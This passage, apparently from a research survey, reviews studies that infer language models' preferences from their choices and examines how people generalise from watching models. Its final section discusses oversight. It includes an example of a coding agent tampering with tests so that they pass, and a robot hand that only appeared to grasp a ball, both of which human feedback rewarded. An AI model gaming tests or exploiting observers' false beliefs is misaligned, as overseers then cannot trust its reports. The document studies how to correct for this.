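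Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closest to the robot studies because they infer the weights in a trade-off whose features are known. Four model configurations read descriptions of patients and diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate query, they estimated the probability of the illness. The researchers used both answers to infer how each configuration weighed a missed illness and a deferral against a false alarm.

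Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is to rule out the illness below a probability of 15%, defer between 15% and 40%, and diagnose it above 40%. If deferring were 0.1 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should defer between 2.5% and 90%.

The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best policy under different sets of costs. In the last column, the prompt also gave the true probability, and Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs again from the new decisions.

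| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred with the probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which any very low cost of deferring would explain. Still, the reported costs were a poor guide to what the models did, so asking a model about its trade-offs can't replace observing its behaviour.

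Stating the probability should change only the models' beliefs, but the last column shows that it also changed the inferred costs, and the models acted as if deferring had become worse. A doctor who learned a model's trade-offs from one form of prompt could not assume they still held after adding a risk score.

### From one situation to another

Even stable choices in a test may not carry over to other settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared three models' choices in 15 tests, ten of them established and five new, with their play in three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a resource. They scored every outcome, up to a constant scale, by

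$$U = \theta_m[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

where $X$ is the model's earnings, $Y$ its partner's and $E$ the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_m$ sets how much earnings matter and $\theta_a$ how much of that weight goes to the partner. The other two weights cover inequality and the environment. To avoid mistaking poor planning for selfishness, Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead each model planned, how often it repeated itself and how often it chose at random. As with robots, this works only if their assumptions about the mistakes are right.

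All three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost no weight in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. Someone who had seen only the tests would have expected them to play much more generously. The models may have been less generous in the games because the prompt disclosed that their partners followed scripted rules, so nobody obviously deserved generosity. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, so some of what an observer learns may transfer between similar situations.

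Instructions changed the inferred preferences in roughly the intended direction, but not equally in every game. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on it averaged 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.423 in one about a shared resource. In the second game, taking less can also raise a player's own earnings, so concern for the environment is harder to tell apart from self-interest.

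Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they choose when given options. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low.

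A panel of other language models, judging without information about the outcome on offer, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models being tested could do better, since work they wrote after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. So a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a model will work harder for the ones it ranks highly. The rankings may still predict other choices, as Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused.

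An agent's tools also affect what its behaviour reveals. Wang and colleagues told their 20 models to do whatever they liked. When the models could only write, their essays were much alike, and 84% were contemplative in tone. When they had a web browser and a command line, they behaved differently from one another, in ways their essays would not have led a reader to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

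### What people infer from watching

All the studies of language models so far used statistical methods to infer preferences, often from hundreds or thousands of choices, whereas a person may see only a few. The most detailed study of how people generalise from so little concerns ability, not preference. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. The paper uses the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that links what people have seen to what they then expect.

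Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from mathematics to law. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs for which they would. Its success shows that people generalise in fairly regular ways.

A more capable model can serve people worse if its abilities don't follow the pattern they expect. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, the second model gets a third wrong. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in the models of the time. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger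 models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident.

People might generalise more readily about preferences, since they expect a cautious person to be cautious in many situations. But they could make the same kind of mistake. A user who sees an agent ask permission before deleting a file may wrongly expect it to ask before sending an email.

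There seem to be hardly any experiments in which people watch a language-model agent make choices and then predict its next ones. In one of the closest, from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants saw three trajectories of an agent in a grid world and the beginning of a fourth, then predicted the agent's next five steps. But the agents followed fixed scripts, and the task tested whether people could recognise a routine rather than a trade-off.

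*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) had people play against ChatGPT and Claude in a game won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Participants didn't see the models' guesses until the end, so the experiment measured what they expected beforehand. Both models, which are now very old, guessed 50, and any lower guess would have beaten them. People who expect a rational opponent can therefore start with a wrong belief, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly watching the models play would correct it.

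In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people play six rounds of a cooperation game with each of five agents instructed to express different personality traits. People cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, so they responded to differences between the agents. But they could also talk to the agents, and their decision to cooperate doesn't show what they expected each agent to do.

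### Feedback on what people think happened

Misreading an agent can also affect how it behaves in future, because developers use people's judgements to train it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to hold the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and people rewarded this behaviour by approving it.

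Lang and Forré propose to credit feedback to what the person believed the agent did. In their model, a trajectory $\xi$ really has each feature $\omega$ to the degree $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, but a person who makes the observation $o$ believes the degree is $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. If $R_\omega$ is how much the person values the feature, the true value of the behaviour and the feedback are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

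Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program and sees only whether its tests pass. The person values a repair at 5 points and tampering with the tests at −10.

| What the agent did | What the person believes | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the program | It repaired the program | 5 | 5 |
| Tampered with the tests | It repaired the program | 5 | −10 |

A training method that takes the feedback at face value will reward tampering as much as repairing. A method that accounts for what the person believed will attribute both scores to repairs, but any value for tampering would still fit the feedback, because the person never thought tampering had happened. If the person were shown one case in which the tampering is visible, they would score it at −10, and the method could then correct the score for the hidden case too.

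Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. The feedback determines the value of every trajectory if scaling and adding the combinations of features that people believe they have seen can produce every combination that really occurs. In the example, people must at some point recognise both a repair and tampering, but they don't have to recognise them every time.

The proof assumes the developer knows which features people care about and what people believe after each observation. Lang and Forré accept that this is unrealistic. They show that a more flexible model can be enough, provided it can represent everything the exact model could, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and they leave testing the idea to future research.
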